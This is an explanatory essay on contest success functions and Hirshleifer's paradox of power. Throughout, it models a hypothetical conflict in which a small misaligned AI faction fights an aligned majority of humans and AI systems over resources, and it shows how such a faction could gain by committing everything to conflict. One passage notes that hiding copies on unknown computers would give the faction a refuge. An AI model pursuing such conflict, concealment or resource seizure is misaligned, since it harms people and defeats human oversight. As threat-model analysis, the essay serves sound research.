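# Contest success functions and the paradox of power in conflict between aligned and misaligned AI

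## What is being asked when a small misaligned AI faction faces a richer aligned majority?

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance, or their share, of a prize, and do not get the spending back if they lose. Wars, lawsuits, lobbying campaigns and elections are all contests in this sense. A contest success function is the formula that turns each side's spending on the fight into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. Economists use these formulas to work out how much rivals will spend, who will come out ahead, and how much they will waste. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that in many of these models the poorer side ends up closer to its rival in wealth than it began, a result he named the paradox of power.

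Suppose that some AI systems come to pursue goals that their developers and users would reject, and that this misaligned faction has far fewer resources than the aligned majority, meaning the humans and AI systems that oppose it. If the paradox of power holds in this setting, the faction will not necessarily lose ground. Much would then depend on how fighting works and on how gains and losses are measured.

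### Fighting as a use of resources

A side that builds weapons or hires lawyers could have used the same people and materials to produce goods. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* describes two ways of making a living: producing goods for exchange, and taking what others have produced. Production increases the total, while taking redistributes it and uses some of it up in the struggle. Hirshleifer argues that both belong to economics because they involve scarce means and deliberate choices, although Alfred Marshall's standard textbook, *Principles of Economics*, had no index entry for war, crime or politics.

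Conflict differs from ordinary production in how its inputs combine. In a factory, one person's labour adds to the value of another's, whereas the parties to a conflict choose costly inputs that work against one another (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025, *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*). Those inputs can be means of violence or of persuasion, as when two litigants spend money to convince the same judge. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) point out in *Economics of Conflict* that arming often serves as a deterrent or a bargaining tool, and that it takes resources away from production even if no one attacks.

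The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, better known for his work on econometrics, was probably the first to formally model the choice between producing and taking, in a 1954 book on why some regions grow rich and others do not. Garfinkel and Skaperdas judge that this part of his work had no discernible influence. Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the later literature to papers on rent-seeking by Gordon Tullock (1967 and 1980) and Anne Krueger (1974). Rent-seeking is spending money to win a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, without producing anything by it. Hirshleifer then applied the same tools to fighting in general. From 1988 on he published models in which each side divides its resources between production and conflict, and he compared different formulas that might link effort to success. His short list of forerunners includes Tullock, Thomas Schelling on threats and deterrence,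 and Kenneth Boulding on survival in conflict, but not Haavelmo.

### A small example

All these models use two quantities. Resources (R) are everything a side has, and fighting effort (F) is the part it puts into conflict instead of production. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, describes the contest success function as having fighting efforts as inputs and degrees of success as outputs.

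Suppose that two equally strong rivals, A and B, contest a prize worth 100, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total fighting effort. This is the simplest contest success function in common use. Suppose also that B spends 25 on fighting. If A spends 16, its chance of winning is 16/41, or about 0.39, so it can expect 39 from the prize and is left with 23 after subtracting its spending. If A spends 36, its chance rises to 0.59, but it is again left with 23. If A spends 25, it is left with 25. No other amount leaves it with more, so 25 is A's best response to B's 25.

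The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* derive the general rule for A's best response in such a contest. With a prize of 100, A's best effort is √(100 × B's effort) − B's effort.

| B spends | A's best response | A's chance of winning | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 16 | 24 | 0.60 | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 49 | 21 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 81 | 9 | 0.10 | 1 |
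| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fights harder as B does, up to a point, and then begins to give up, because winning has become too expensive.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side gains by changing its own. If B spends 16, A does best to spend 24, but B's best response to 24 is to spend almost 25. These adjustments stop only when both sides spend 25, which is the only equilibrium here. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show more generally that, under this contest success function, each of two equal rivals spends a quarter of the prize.

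Each side expects to end with 25, whereas an even split with no fighting effort would have given each 50. But mutual disarmament isn't an equilibrium, because if one side puts no effort into fighting, the other can take almost the whole prize with very little effort. To keep the 50, the two sides would need an enforceable agreement, and in the basic models nobody can enforce one.

### Five units against ninety-five

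A had enough resources to choose 25, but a small faction may not. The example from here on is a misaligned faction with 5 units of resources against an aligned majority with 95. The units can be read as computing power, which gives the faction 5 per cent of the total. This is a simplification, since real holdings would be hard to measure and computing power is not all that matters in a fight. The figures for this example are calculated from the models' formulas, and none of the works named here reports them.

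Suppose the faction has 5 units of resources, the majority has 95, and each unit put into production yields one unit of income. If neither side fights, each keeps what it produces, so the faction earns 5 and the majority 95. Now suppose the two sides fight over everything they produce, as in Hirshleifer's best-known model. The faction puts all 5 of its units into fighting, and the majority puts in 20 and produces 75 with the rest. (These efforts are chosen for round numbers and are not an equilibrium.) The faction supplies 5 of the 25 units of fighting effort, so it wins a fifth of the 75, or 15.

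### What counts as gaining ground

By one measure, the faction has done well if its share has grown. It started with 5 per cent of all resources and now has 20 per cent of all income. The paradox of power is also a relative claim. It concerns the gap between the two sides, which can narrow while both become poorer.

The faction in the example also gains in absolute income, with 15 units against the 5 it would have earned in peace. But share and income can move in opposite directions. If the fighting also destroyed most of what the majority had made and left only 20 units to divide, the faction's fifth would be 4 units. Its share would still have quadrupled, but its income would have fallen. If instead peaceful growth doubled total income to 200 and the faction received 6, it would be richer than before with a share of only 3 per cent. A faction might prefer that outcome if it cares about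 what it can do with its resources, but not if it cares about its strength relative to the majority.

A third question is whether the faction survives, which its share and income alone don't determine. Boulding used the word "viability" for a party's ability to guarantee its own survival against opposed force. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) includes this idea in a formal model, where a balance between armed rivals can last only if each side's income exceeds a viability minimum, the least it needs to keep going. The faction that ended the war with 4 units survives if it needs 3 to keep running, but not if it needs 4.5, even though its share of the total has never been higher.

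These tests also apply to the majority, and it can be more worrying when they give different results there. In the example, the majority falls from 95 units to 60, a heavy loss that may still leave it ample resources for recovery. Whether it has those 60 units depends on what a success of 0.2 means.

### A fifth for certain, or one chance in five of everything

A contest success function yields a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a share of the prize or as a probability of winning all of it. If the number is 0.2 for the faction, the share reading gives it 15 of the 75 units for certain and leaves 60 to the majority. On the probability reading, the faction has one chance in five of taking all 75 and otherwise gets nothing. Corchón allows for both readings, and much of the literature moves between them without comment.

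The two readings give the same average outcome. A four-in-five chance of 75 is worth 60 on average, which is also what the majority gets under the division. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the readings are equivalent when the rivals are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, but that what actually happens to each side can differ greatly. Risk neutrality is a strange assumption for a majority that includes all of humanity, because it would imply indifference between a certain loss of one fifth and a one-in-five chance of losing everything.

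Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, shows that when both sides dislike risk, they prefer dividing the prize in proportion to their chances of winning to fighting over all of it. A common way to model this dislike is to let a side's satisfaction grow with the square root of what it holds, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Such a majority would accept 48 units for certain in place of its four-in-five chance of 75, although the gamble is worth 60 on average. A faction with the same attitude would accept as little as 3 in place of its one-in-five chance. Both sides would therefore prefer any split of the 75 units that gave the faction more than 3 and less than 27 to a fight.

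That is reassuring only where a settlement is possible. The prize has to be divisible, and sole control of a government or a critical computer system may not be. The sides must also be able to trust that the division will last. Skaperdas also stresses that victory in war tends to bring the winner compounding, long-term rewards, while an armed peace tends to preserve things as they are. A side that cares a lot about the future may therefore choose to fight even though a settlement would leave it better off today.

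Both readings give each side the same average income, but the probability reading is much more dangerous for the majority. Under the share reading, the majority loses a fifth of the prize but still holds most of the resources and can rearm, bargain again or repair its defences. Under the probability reading, it has a one-in-five chance of losing the whole prize. It may then have no means of reversing the result, and the winner's advantage grows with time. A majority that faced three separate contests of this kind would win all three with a probability of only 0.51. The probability reading is also riskier for the faction, which would most likely end with nothing instead of a guaranteed 15 units.

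### Two opposed intuitions

If a misaligned faction has 5 units of resources and the aligned majority has 95, most people's first thought is that the majority will win because it can put far more resources into the conflict and still have plenty left. The arithmetic supports this if both sides fight with equal intensity. When each puts half of its resources into the conflict, their efforts are 2.5 and 47.5, and the faction's success is 0.05, the same as its initial share of resources.

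The rival intuition is that the desperate side wins because it fights harder. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) cite Vietnam as a notable case of a small nation that defeated a larger one. One war chosen for its outcome is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a smaller side can offset its disadvantage by committing a larger share of its resources. If the faction commits all 5 of its units and the majority commits only 5 of its 95, the odds are even.

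The majority could hold the faction's success down to 0.05 again by putting all 95 of its units into fighting, but then neither side would produce anything for it to win. Its wealth lets it fight harder but also gives it a great deal to lose by fighting. How much a rich majority will commit to fighting therefore depends on its incentives as well as its size.

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) mostly sided with the second intuition, though his explanation doesn't rely on desperation in the ordinary sense. Poorer contenders put relatively more into conflict because it is rational for them to do so. He also found that when fighting is decisive enough, so that an advantage in effort produces a large advantage in success, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one.

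## How does fighting effort turn into a chance of winning?

The faction's one-fifth chance of success, for an effort of 5 against 20, depends on the assumption that success is proportional to effort. Other contest success functions give very different chances for the same efforts, and most of the literature uses one of two families of these functions.

### Ratios and differences

In the ratio form, which Tullock used in his work on rent-seeking, side 1's success is

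p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

where F1 and F2 are the two fighting efforts and m is decisiveness. The odds of winning, p1/p2, are then (F1/F2)^m. A side with twice its rival's effort has odds of 2 to 1 if m is 1, 4 to 1 if m is 2 and 8 to 1 if m is 3. As m approaches zero, the contest approaches a coin toss that effort can't influence. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, as it is in the combat equations that Lanchester published in 1916.

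Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, complained that the rent-seeking literature had ignored a second and equally interesting family. In the difference form, only the gap between the efforts matters:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(F2 − F1)))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and k is decisiveness. Each extra unit of lead multiplies the odds by the same factor. If k is 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's own examples, a lead of about 17 units doubles the odds, whether the sides put in 20 units or 2,000.

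The table gives the success of the side with the smaller effort.

| Efforts | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 2 | Difference form, k = 0.04 | Difference form, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 10 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 50 against 100 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

Multiplying both efforts by ten leaves their ratio unchanged, so the ratio form gives the weaker side the same chance of winning in both rows. But the gap between the efforts grows from 5 to 50, so under the difference form the weaker side's chance falls sharply.

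The choice of form determines whether the faction's success changes when both sides grow in proportion. If m is 1 and k is 0.092, both forms give the faction a success of 0.20 for an effort of 5 against 20. If both sides later have ten times as much computing power and spend it in the same proportions, the ratio form still gives 0.20, while the difference form gives about one in a million. Knowing that the faction has 5 per cent of all resources is therefore enough under the ratio form, but the difference form also requires knowing the total.

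Corchón counts it against the difference form that the chances of winning depend on whether spending is measured in dollars or cents. Rescaling k along with the unit removes this inconsistency, but k still can't be interpreted without its unit, whereas the ratio form's m is a pure number that can be compared across wars, lawsuits and elections.

### Hirshleifer's case for the difference form

Under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything to any opponent that spends anything. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, because a country may sensibly surrender even to an aggressor it cannot appease if it expects to keep something. It usually can expect this, since the victor must use resources to find and extract the spoils even when nobody resists. Under the difference form with k at 0.092, a faction that spends nothing against the majority's 20 still has a success of 0.14, compared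 with 0.20 if it spends all 5 of its units. This is why submission, and even peace on both sides, can be an equilibrium under the difference form but never under the ratio form.

If neither side fights, the difference form gives each side half the prize, however unequal their resources, because the formula depends only on the effort put into fighting. A faction with 5 units of resources would get as much as a majority with 95. Economists who use the ratio form usually assume the same even split when both efforts are zero.

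Hirshleifer also appealed to military experience, where an army gains enormously when it grows from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. Each added unit should therefore be worth more than the last until the forces are equal, and less after that. The difference form has this shape. Against an opponent who spends 100, with k = 0.04, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by about 0.004 when it spends 50 and by about 0.01 when it spends 100.

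In the ratio form, when m is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort adds less to a side's chance of winning than the one before. When m is above 1, returns rise at first, but they start to fall once that chance reaches (m − 1)/(2m), which is always less than one half. If m is 3 and the opponent's effort is 100, this happens at an effort of about 79.

Hirshleifer cited T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War as evidence. In Dupuy's curves, returns generally began to fall when forces were slightly unequal, and Dupuy attributed this offset from equality to the greater effectiveness of German units. This fits the difference form, but it doesn't rule out a ratio form with high decisiveness. With m at 5, returns in the ratio form begin to fall at an effort of 92 against 100, which is also close to equality.

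Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information, and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference form to apply where there are refuges, where information is imperfect, and where the winner grows tired or distracted. A faction would have a refuge if it could hide copies of itself on computers unknown to the majority, but not if it were confined to a single monitored data centre.

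These arguments rest on plausibility and support only part of the difference form. A refuge explains why a side that spends nothing might keep something, but not why spending 50 against 100 should give a much lower chance of winning than spending 5 against 10.

### What the axioms require

In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) asked which general properties lead to each formula. Three of his axioms, as Corchón sets them out, are easy to accept: any positive effort gives a side some chance of winning, more effort raises a side's chance and lowers its rivals' chances, and two sides that swap efforts also swap chances.

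The other two axioms concern contests with three or more potential participants. Independence means that the outcome among those who take part does not depend on the efforts of anyone who stays out. Consistency means that when one contestant drops out, the chances of the rest keep the same proportions to one another. The five axioms together are equivalent to a formula in which each side's effort has some impact f(F), and its success is its own impact divided by everyone's:

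p1 = f(F1) / (f(F1) + f(F2) + ...)

One more property is needed to determine the function f. If multiplying every effort by the same number changes nobody's chances (scale invariance), then f(F) must be F^m, which gives the ratio form. If instead adding the same amount to every effort changes nobody's chances, then f(F) must be exp(kF), which gives the difference form.

Scale invariance also explains why the ratio form is discontinuous when both efforts are zero. Efforts of 0.001 and 0.002 give the same chances as 5 and 10, and efforts of 0.001 and 0.004 give the same chances as 5 and 20. The chances depend on the ratio of the efforts however small they become, so no value at zero can make the function continuous there. Corchón notes that a scale-invariant function without this discontinuity would have to be constant, so effort would make no difference.

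Corchón finds consistency debatable and gives a counterexample. Three teams play a league in which each pair meets twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 always takes four points from its matches against Team 2, which gets one, and Team 2 always beats Team 3 twice. Half the time Team 3 beats Team 1 twice, and Team 2 wins the league with seven points. The other half of the time Team 1 beats Team 3 twice and wins the league with ten. Team 1 therefore wins with probability one half, but it would be certain to win if Team 3, which never wins the league, withdrew.

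With only two sides, the independence and consistency axioms impose no restriction, because no contest remains once either side drops out. The remaining axioms and scale invariance allow many functions besides the ratio form, so the axioms give little support for using the ratio form in a contest between one faction and a united majority. In a contest among many parties, the axioms would rule out every function except the ratio form, but consistency may well fail in that case.

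### Luck in the fight

The formulas can also come from assumptions about luck, in a model where each side's performance depends on its effort and on chance, and the better performance wins.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the first such derivation of the ratio form to an exercise in a 1992 book by Hirshleifer and John Riley. Each side's performance is its effort, F1 or F2, multiplied by a random number that represents luck and comes from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The probability that side 2's performance falls below some level x is 1 − exp(−x/F2). Averaging this over side 1's possible performances gives side 1's chance of winning, 1 − F2/(F1 + F2). This equals F1/(F1 + F2), the ratio form with m equal to 1.

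Hao Jia later extended the result to any m and any number of sides by assuming a different distribution for luck, the inverse exponential. In his derivation, luck matters less when m is higher. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) adds that with more than two sides, multiplicative luck yields the ratio form only if it follows this distribution. This condition is restrictive, and there is no general reason to expect luck in war to meet it.

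In the difference form, luck adds to effort instead of multiplying it. If luck follows the extreme-value distribution, which arises from taking the largest of many random draws, the result is exactly Hirshleifer's formula. Daniel McFadden had derived the same formula in 1974 to analyse how people choose among options. If luck follows a bell curve, the result is the probit form, which has a very similar shape but no simple formula.

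This difference in luck explains the table above. When luck adds to effort, its effect doesn't grow with the forces, so it may well make up a gap of 5 units but will rarely make up a gap of 50. When luck multiplies effort, its effect grows in proportion to the forces, so the weaker side's chance of winning stays the same when both forces grow by the same factor.

Which of the two forms is more realistic depends on where the luck comes from. If a whole army carries the same flawed weapon, the harm from the flaw grows in proportion to the army's size. Many small, independent accidents partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the army's size, which is between what the two forms assume.

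Research contests provide a more concrete basis for the ratio form. In a model by Baye and Hoppe (2003), which Jia and colleagues describe, firms pay for trials, each trial yields an idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea wins. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs 5 of 25 trials wins with probability one fifth. The same reasoning would apply to a faction and a majority searching for the same breakthrough, if their trials were independent and equally good. *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2008) extends the case for the ratio form to contests with several prizes, where a noisy ranking of outputs decides who gets each prize.

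Some contests are over what a judge, a regulator or the public will believe. Skaperdas and Vaidya modelled a judge who weighs evidence from two litigants. In their model, the form of the contest success function depends on how spending affects the evidence. If spending determines the strength of a litigant's evidence, the model can give the ratio form with a weight for each side. If spending only raises the probability of finding a piece of evidence of fixed strength, success depends on a difference rather than a ratio.

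### Better fighters, defenders and draws

Both standard forms give equal chances to equal efforts, which is unrealistic if one side fights better or holds a strong defensive position. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss a simple remedy, a weight w between 0 and 1:

p1 = w × F1^m / (w × F1^m + (1 − w) × F2^m)

When both sides put in equal effort, side 1's chance of winning is w. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the example of defenders, who usually, but not always, have the advantage. Jia and colleagues mention litigants who have the truth on their side.

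In the running example, with m at 1 and efforts of 5 against 20, a weight of 0.8 for the faction would raise its chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.50, because a fourfold advantage per unit cancels a fourfold disadvantage in units. A weight of 0.2 would lower its chance to 0.06. If m is above 1 and each of the faction's units is as effective as four of the majority's, the effect is larger, because the formula raises the factor of four to the power m along with the effort. Counting only computing power would miss this kind of advantage.

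A fight can also end with no winner. One formula for this adds a constant s to the total:

p1 = F1 / (s + F1 + F2)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest thinking of the constant s as the effort of a third party, Nature, whose victory is a draw. If s is 25, the faction's effort is 5 and the majority's is 20, the faction wins 10 per cent of fights, the majority wins 40 per cent, and the other 50 per cent are draws. If the efforts rise to 50 and 200, the share of draws falls to 9 per cent.

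Jia instead derived draws by assuming that a side wins only if its performance beats the other's by a large enough margin. In one version of his formula, a side's chance of winning is its own effort divided by the sum of its own effort and c times its rival's. If c is 2, efforts of 5 and 20 give the faction a 0.11 chance of winning and the majority 0.67, with a 0.22 chance of a draw. These chances stay the same if both efforts grow in proportion. Whether draws become rarer as the two sides grow matters most to a faction that only needs to survive, because a draw can leave both sides where they were before the battle.

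### Forms between ratio and difference

Several economists have looked for functions that share features of both families. Alcalde and Dahm proposed one in 2007 that depends on differences in effort but is also scale invariant. In the simplest version with two sides, the stronger side takes a share of the prize equal to its lead divided by its own effort, and the two split the rest equally. The weaker side therefore gets 0.25 of the prize with an effort of 5 against 10 or 50 against 100, and 0.125 with 5 against 20.

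Beviá and Corchón use the relative difference, which is the gap in effort as a fraction of total effort. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, give axioms for a family of difference forms, some of which are scale invariant. The scale-invariant forms compare efforts by subtraction, as Hirshleifer's does, but they give the weaker side the same chance of winning at 50 against 100 as at 5 against 10.

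Another approach is to build a family of functions that contains both standard forms, the ratio form and the difference form. Chakravarty and Maharaj do this in *New contest success functions* (2014) by mixing the axioms behind the two forms. Hwang, in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (2012), starts from a property that both forms share, which he calls a constant elasticity of augmentation.

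Suppose two sides put in efforts of 50 and 100, and the stronger side then adds 10. To keep its chances unchanged, the weaker side must add 10 under the difference form but only 5 under the ratio form. The elasticity is 0 in the difference form and 1 in the ratio form, and Hwang's family of functions also allows values in between. At an elasticity of one half, the weaker side must add about 7. A value near one half would suit a fight in which luck consists of many small, independent accidents.

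### Estimates from battles and games

The choice of functional form can drastically change a model's properties, including whether an equilibrium exists, as Hwang (2009) notes in *Contest Success Functions*. Data would be the natural way to choose, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions for conflict when they wrote their 2006 survey for a handbook of defence economics.

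Hwang then estimated several forms from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, measuring effort by the number of personnel on each side. His wider family of functions allows researchers to estimate the elasticity. A value near 1 would favour the ratio form, and a value near 0 would favour the difference form.

But personnel numbers are a crude measure of effort. Jia and colleagues point out that morale, intelligence and logistics are key to success in battle and hard to quantify. If smaller armies tend to be better supplied, an analysis that counts only personnel will understate how much numbers matter. Researchers on civil war have used casualties as a measure of effort, which is even harder to defend because casualties partly result from how the fighting went.

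How much effort each side makes also depends on how the contest is going. When Jia estimated contest success functions from professional basketball in the United States, he dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players. He also dropped every regular-season game after 31 March, when some teams had little left to play for. War data would be much harder to clean in this way. Commanders reinforce battles that are going badly and avoid battles they expect to lose, so the battles on record are not a random sample.

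The data must also include some wins by the weaker side, because if one group wins every encounter, the estimate of its advantage grows without limit. A majority that had defeated every misaligned system so far could infer that it had a large advantage but couldn't estimate its size.

Even good data may not show which formula is right. Jia and colleagues conclude that the ratio, difference and probit forms are practically indistinguishable in data. Burke and Zinnes (1965) found that the probit form predicted three data sets considerably better than the difference form, but a year later Hohle found that the difference form predicted better in all six of his. Stern compared close approximations of these two forms on results from the 1986 National League baseball season and found that they performed similarly.

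But these comparisons are between two curves of nearly the same shape. The ratio and difference forms differ sharply when contests vary in size, so they should be easier to tell apart with data on both skirmishes and large battles.

Battles in virtual worlds are one possible source of data, and Mildenberger and Pietri (2018) used such worlds in *How does size matter for military success?* Game software can log who took part in a battle and with what equipment, which could solve much of the measurement problem. But a game's designers write its rules of combat, so an estimate of m or k from its battles partly reflects their choices.

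## Why does the poorer side put more of its resources into fighting?

A model that predicts how much effort each side will put into fighting must specify what a side gives up by fighting and what it can win. In Hirshleifer's common-pool model, both depend on production. Hirshleifer assumes that everything the two sides produce goes into one pool, which either can capture.

Caruso explains in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* that Hirshleifer had in mind a steady policy somewhere between all-out struggle and accommodation, rather than a single choice between war and peace.

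### Equal efforts from unequal resources

In the simplest version, a unit of resources yields a unit of output whoever uses it. Total output, I, is then whatever the two sides don't spend on fighting:

I = R1 + R2 − F1 − F2

Side 1's income is p1 × I, where p1 comes from the ratio form. Suppose side 1 moves a small amount of resources from production to fighting. For each unit moved, its share of the pool rises by m × p1 × p2 / F1, which is worth m × p1 × p2 × I / F1 in income. The pool also shrinks by one unit, but side 1 would have kept only the fraction p1 of that unit. It therefore pays to keep moving resources into fighting until the gain has fallen to the level of the loss:

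m × p1 × p2 × I / F1 = p1

Dividing both sides by p1 and rearranging gives side 1's best effort, and the same steps give side 2's:

F1 = m × p2 × I
F2 = m × p1 × I

Dividing one equation by the other gives F1/F2 = p2/p1. In the ratio form, p2/p1 equals (F2/F1)^m, so F1/F2 must equal (F2/F1)^m. If side 1 fought harder than side 2, F1/F2 would be above 1 and (F2/F1)^m would be below 1. If side 2 fought harder, the reverse would be true. The two sides must therefore put equal effort into fighting, even if their resources are unequal.

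When both sides put in equal effort, each gets half the pool and spends m × I / 2 on fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas express each side's effort as m/(m + 1) times the average of the two sides' resources. When m is 1, each side spends a quarter of their joint resources on fighting. The remaining half goes into production, so each side's income is a quarter of the joint resources.

In an example where two sides have 40 and 60 units of resources, each spends 25 on fighting, which is 62.5 per cent of the poorer side's resources and about 42 per cent of the richer side's. They produce 15 and 35 units with the rest, and each takes half of the combined 50. Hirshleifer called it the strong form of the paradox of power when sides with unequal resources end with the same income.

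The poorer side now has as much as the richer side, but fighting has left both worse off. Each has 25, whereas in peace the poorer side would have earned 40 and the richer side 60.

These efforts of 25 are the same as in the fixed-prize contest over 100 units. When m is 1, side 1's income, p1 × (R1 + R2 − F1 − F2), simplifies to p1 × (R1 + R2) − F1. This is its payoff in a contest over a fixed prize equal to both sides' combined resources, where each side subtracts its own effort from its expected winnings.

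When everything goes into a common pool, it makes no difference who contributed what, so two sides with the same options make the same choice. Here both spend 25 on fighting, which is a larger fraction of the poorer side's 40 than of the richer side's 60. Much of the strong form of the paradox therefore comes from the assumption of a common pool.

### The three-to-one limit

Initial resources still matter in one respect, because a side can't put more into fighting than it has. If one side has 20 units and the other has 80, each would want to put in 25, but the poorer side has only 20.

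The poorer side has enough resources to match the richer side's effort only if the richer side has at most (2 + m)/m times as much. When fighting is less decisive (m is lower), both sides put less into it and the limit rises, from three to one at m = 1 to five to one at m = 0.5. Beyond the limit, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and produces nothing, so its only income is what it takes from the richer side.

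Beyond the limit, the strong form fails because the richer side puts in more effort and gets more of the pool. The weak form, in which incomes are unequal but less unequal than the resources were, can still hold. It always does when m is 1, but it can fail when fighting is much more decisive.

A majority with 95 units has 19 times as much as a faction with 5. For the strong form to hold between them, m could be no higher than 1/9. At m = 1/9, each side would spend 5 units on fighting and end with 45. But with m that low, a side that spends twice as much on fighting as its rival has only 1.08 to 1 odds of winning. The faction would match the majority's income mostly because effort hardly affects the outcome.

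### Five against ninety-five in equilibrium

When m is 1, the faction spends all 5 of its units on fighting, and the majority's best effort is F2 = p1 × I. With p1 = 5/(5 + F2) and I = 95 − F2, this becomes

F2 × (5 + F2) = 5 × (95 − F2)

which rearranges to (F2 + 5)² = 500. The majority therefore spends about 17.4 units, or 18 per cent of its resources, and produces 77.6 with the rest.

The faction has supplied 5 of the 22.4 units of fighting effort, so its success is 22.4 per cent. If success means a share of the 77.6 units, the faction receives 17.4 and the majority 60.3. If it means a probability, the faction has a 22.4 per cent chance of taking all 77.6. The majority began with 19 times the faction's resources, but its income is on average about three and a half times the faction's.

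The same steps work for any faction below the three-to-one limit. Total fighting effort is the square root of R1 × (R1 + R2), and the faction's success is the square root of its share of all resources. A faction with 1 per cent of resources therefore has a success of 10 per cent, and one with 25 per cent has 50 per cent. The table uses 100 units in total and m = 1.

| Faction's resources | Faction's effort | Majority's effort | Total output | Faction's success | Faction's income | Majority's income |
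|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 81.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 17.4 | 77.6 | 0.22 | 17.4 | 60.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 0.32 | 21.6 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 24.0 | 60.0 | 0.40 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 40 | 25 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The faction's success grows with the square root of its share of resources, so the first few units matter most. One unit out of 100 gives it a success of 10 per cent, but it needs four units to double that. To halve the faction's success by taking away its resources, the majority would have to take three quarters of them.

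The poorer side does best, compared with peace, in the cases that the weak form describes. By fighting, a faction with 1 unit of resources raises its income ninefold, and one with 5 units raises it more than threefold. A faction with 25 units breaks even, and a larger one loses. A small faction has little to lose and a large pool to draw on, whereas a faction with 40 units gives up substantial production of its own.

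Destruction would reduce these gains without changing how much either side puts into fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider a war that destroys a fixed fraction of output. If half is lost, an extra unit of fighting wins half as much as before, but the production it displaces would also have been worth half as much, so the best amount for each side to put into fighting stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the faction with 5 units, and fighting could destroy up to 71 per cent of output before its average income fell below the 5 units it would have earned in peace.

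The table also implies that the two sides waste less on fighting when they are very unequal. Total effort is 50 units when the faction has 25 or more, 22.4 when it has 5, and 10 when it has 1.

Evidence on whether real conflicts follow this pattern is mixed. Bakshi and Dasgupta, in *Internal v. External Rent-seeking with In-group Inequality and Public Good Provision*, cite a study by Mitra and Ray, who found that conflict between Hindus and Muslims in India intensified when the income gap between them narrowed, which fits the model. But they also cite work by Cederman and colleagues to support the opposite idea, that a group is more likely to start a conflict when the gap between its income and that of others is larger. These studies test the model only indirectly, because they measure whether groups clash and how violently, not what share of its resources each side commits.

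### Why production pays the poorer side so little

At the equilibrium, the faction's last unit of fighting effort adds about 2.7 units to its income. If the faction used that unit for production instead, the pool would grow by one unit and the faction would keep 0.22 of it. The unit therefore adds about 12 times as much to the faction's income when used for fighting. The majority's last unit adds 0.78 to its income whether it is used for fighting or production.

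The faction puts more of its resources into fighting because its small share of the pool means it keeps little of what it produces, and because the pool consists entirely of the majority's output. Caruso considers the extreme case of a side with almost no resources. The return on its production falls to zero along with its share, while the return on its fighting stays positive. If the majority puts 17.4 units into fighting, the faction's first small amount of fighting would bring in almost five times the resources it used.

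The majority could fight harder, but its output would shrink. If it spent 45 units on fighting, its success would rise to 90 per cent, but it would produce only 50 units, and its income would be 45. If it spent only 5, it would produce 90 and lose half, which also leaves 45. Spending 17.4 leaves it with 60.3, the most it can get against a faction that spends all its resources on fighting.

Caruso describes fighting as the poorer side's chance to "tax" its opponent's production. Hirshleifer thought the paradox of power also explained why political systems redistribute income from rich to poor.

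Hirshleifer's historical examples include poor nomadic tribes that preyed on wealthier cities and empires. These examples show that poor raiders can profit from rich neighbours, but they fit the common-pool model less well because nomads could move away with their herds, while a city's grain stores stayed in place. If cities couldn't easily seize what the nomads had, the nomads' success may have depended as much on being hard to reach as on fighting harder.

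### Wealth outside the pool

If the sides fight over only part of what they own, the strong form fails even though their efforts may still be equal. Suppose again that two sides have 40 and 60 units, but now they fight over a fixed prize of 50 and keep whatever they don't spend. When m is 1, each spends a quarter of the prize, or 12.5, and receives half of it. They end with 52.5 and 72.5, so the gap between them is still 20 units.

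Secure wealth also reduces fighting. In a model by Skaperdas and Vaidya, two sides fight over the insecure part of a fixed income, and each side's spending on arms is proportional to that part. If fighting destroys half of what is contested and total income is 100, each side spends 12.5 when none of the income is secure and 2.5 when four fifths of it is. The amount of fighting between the faction and the majority therefore depends on how much of the majority's output the faction could take. The figure of 17.4 units assumes that none of that output is secure.

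The strong form also depends on how production works. Hirshleifer's general model includes an index of complementarity, which measures how much each side's work raises the value of the other's, and the derivation above sets this index to its lowest value. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1997), in *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities*, use a more general form of production and find that a side's share of income rises with its initial resources. Being richer is then an advantage even for sides that have enough resources for any effort they want.

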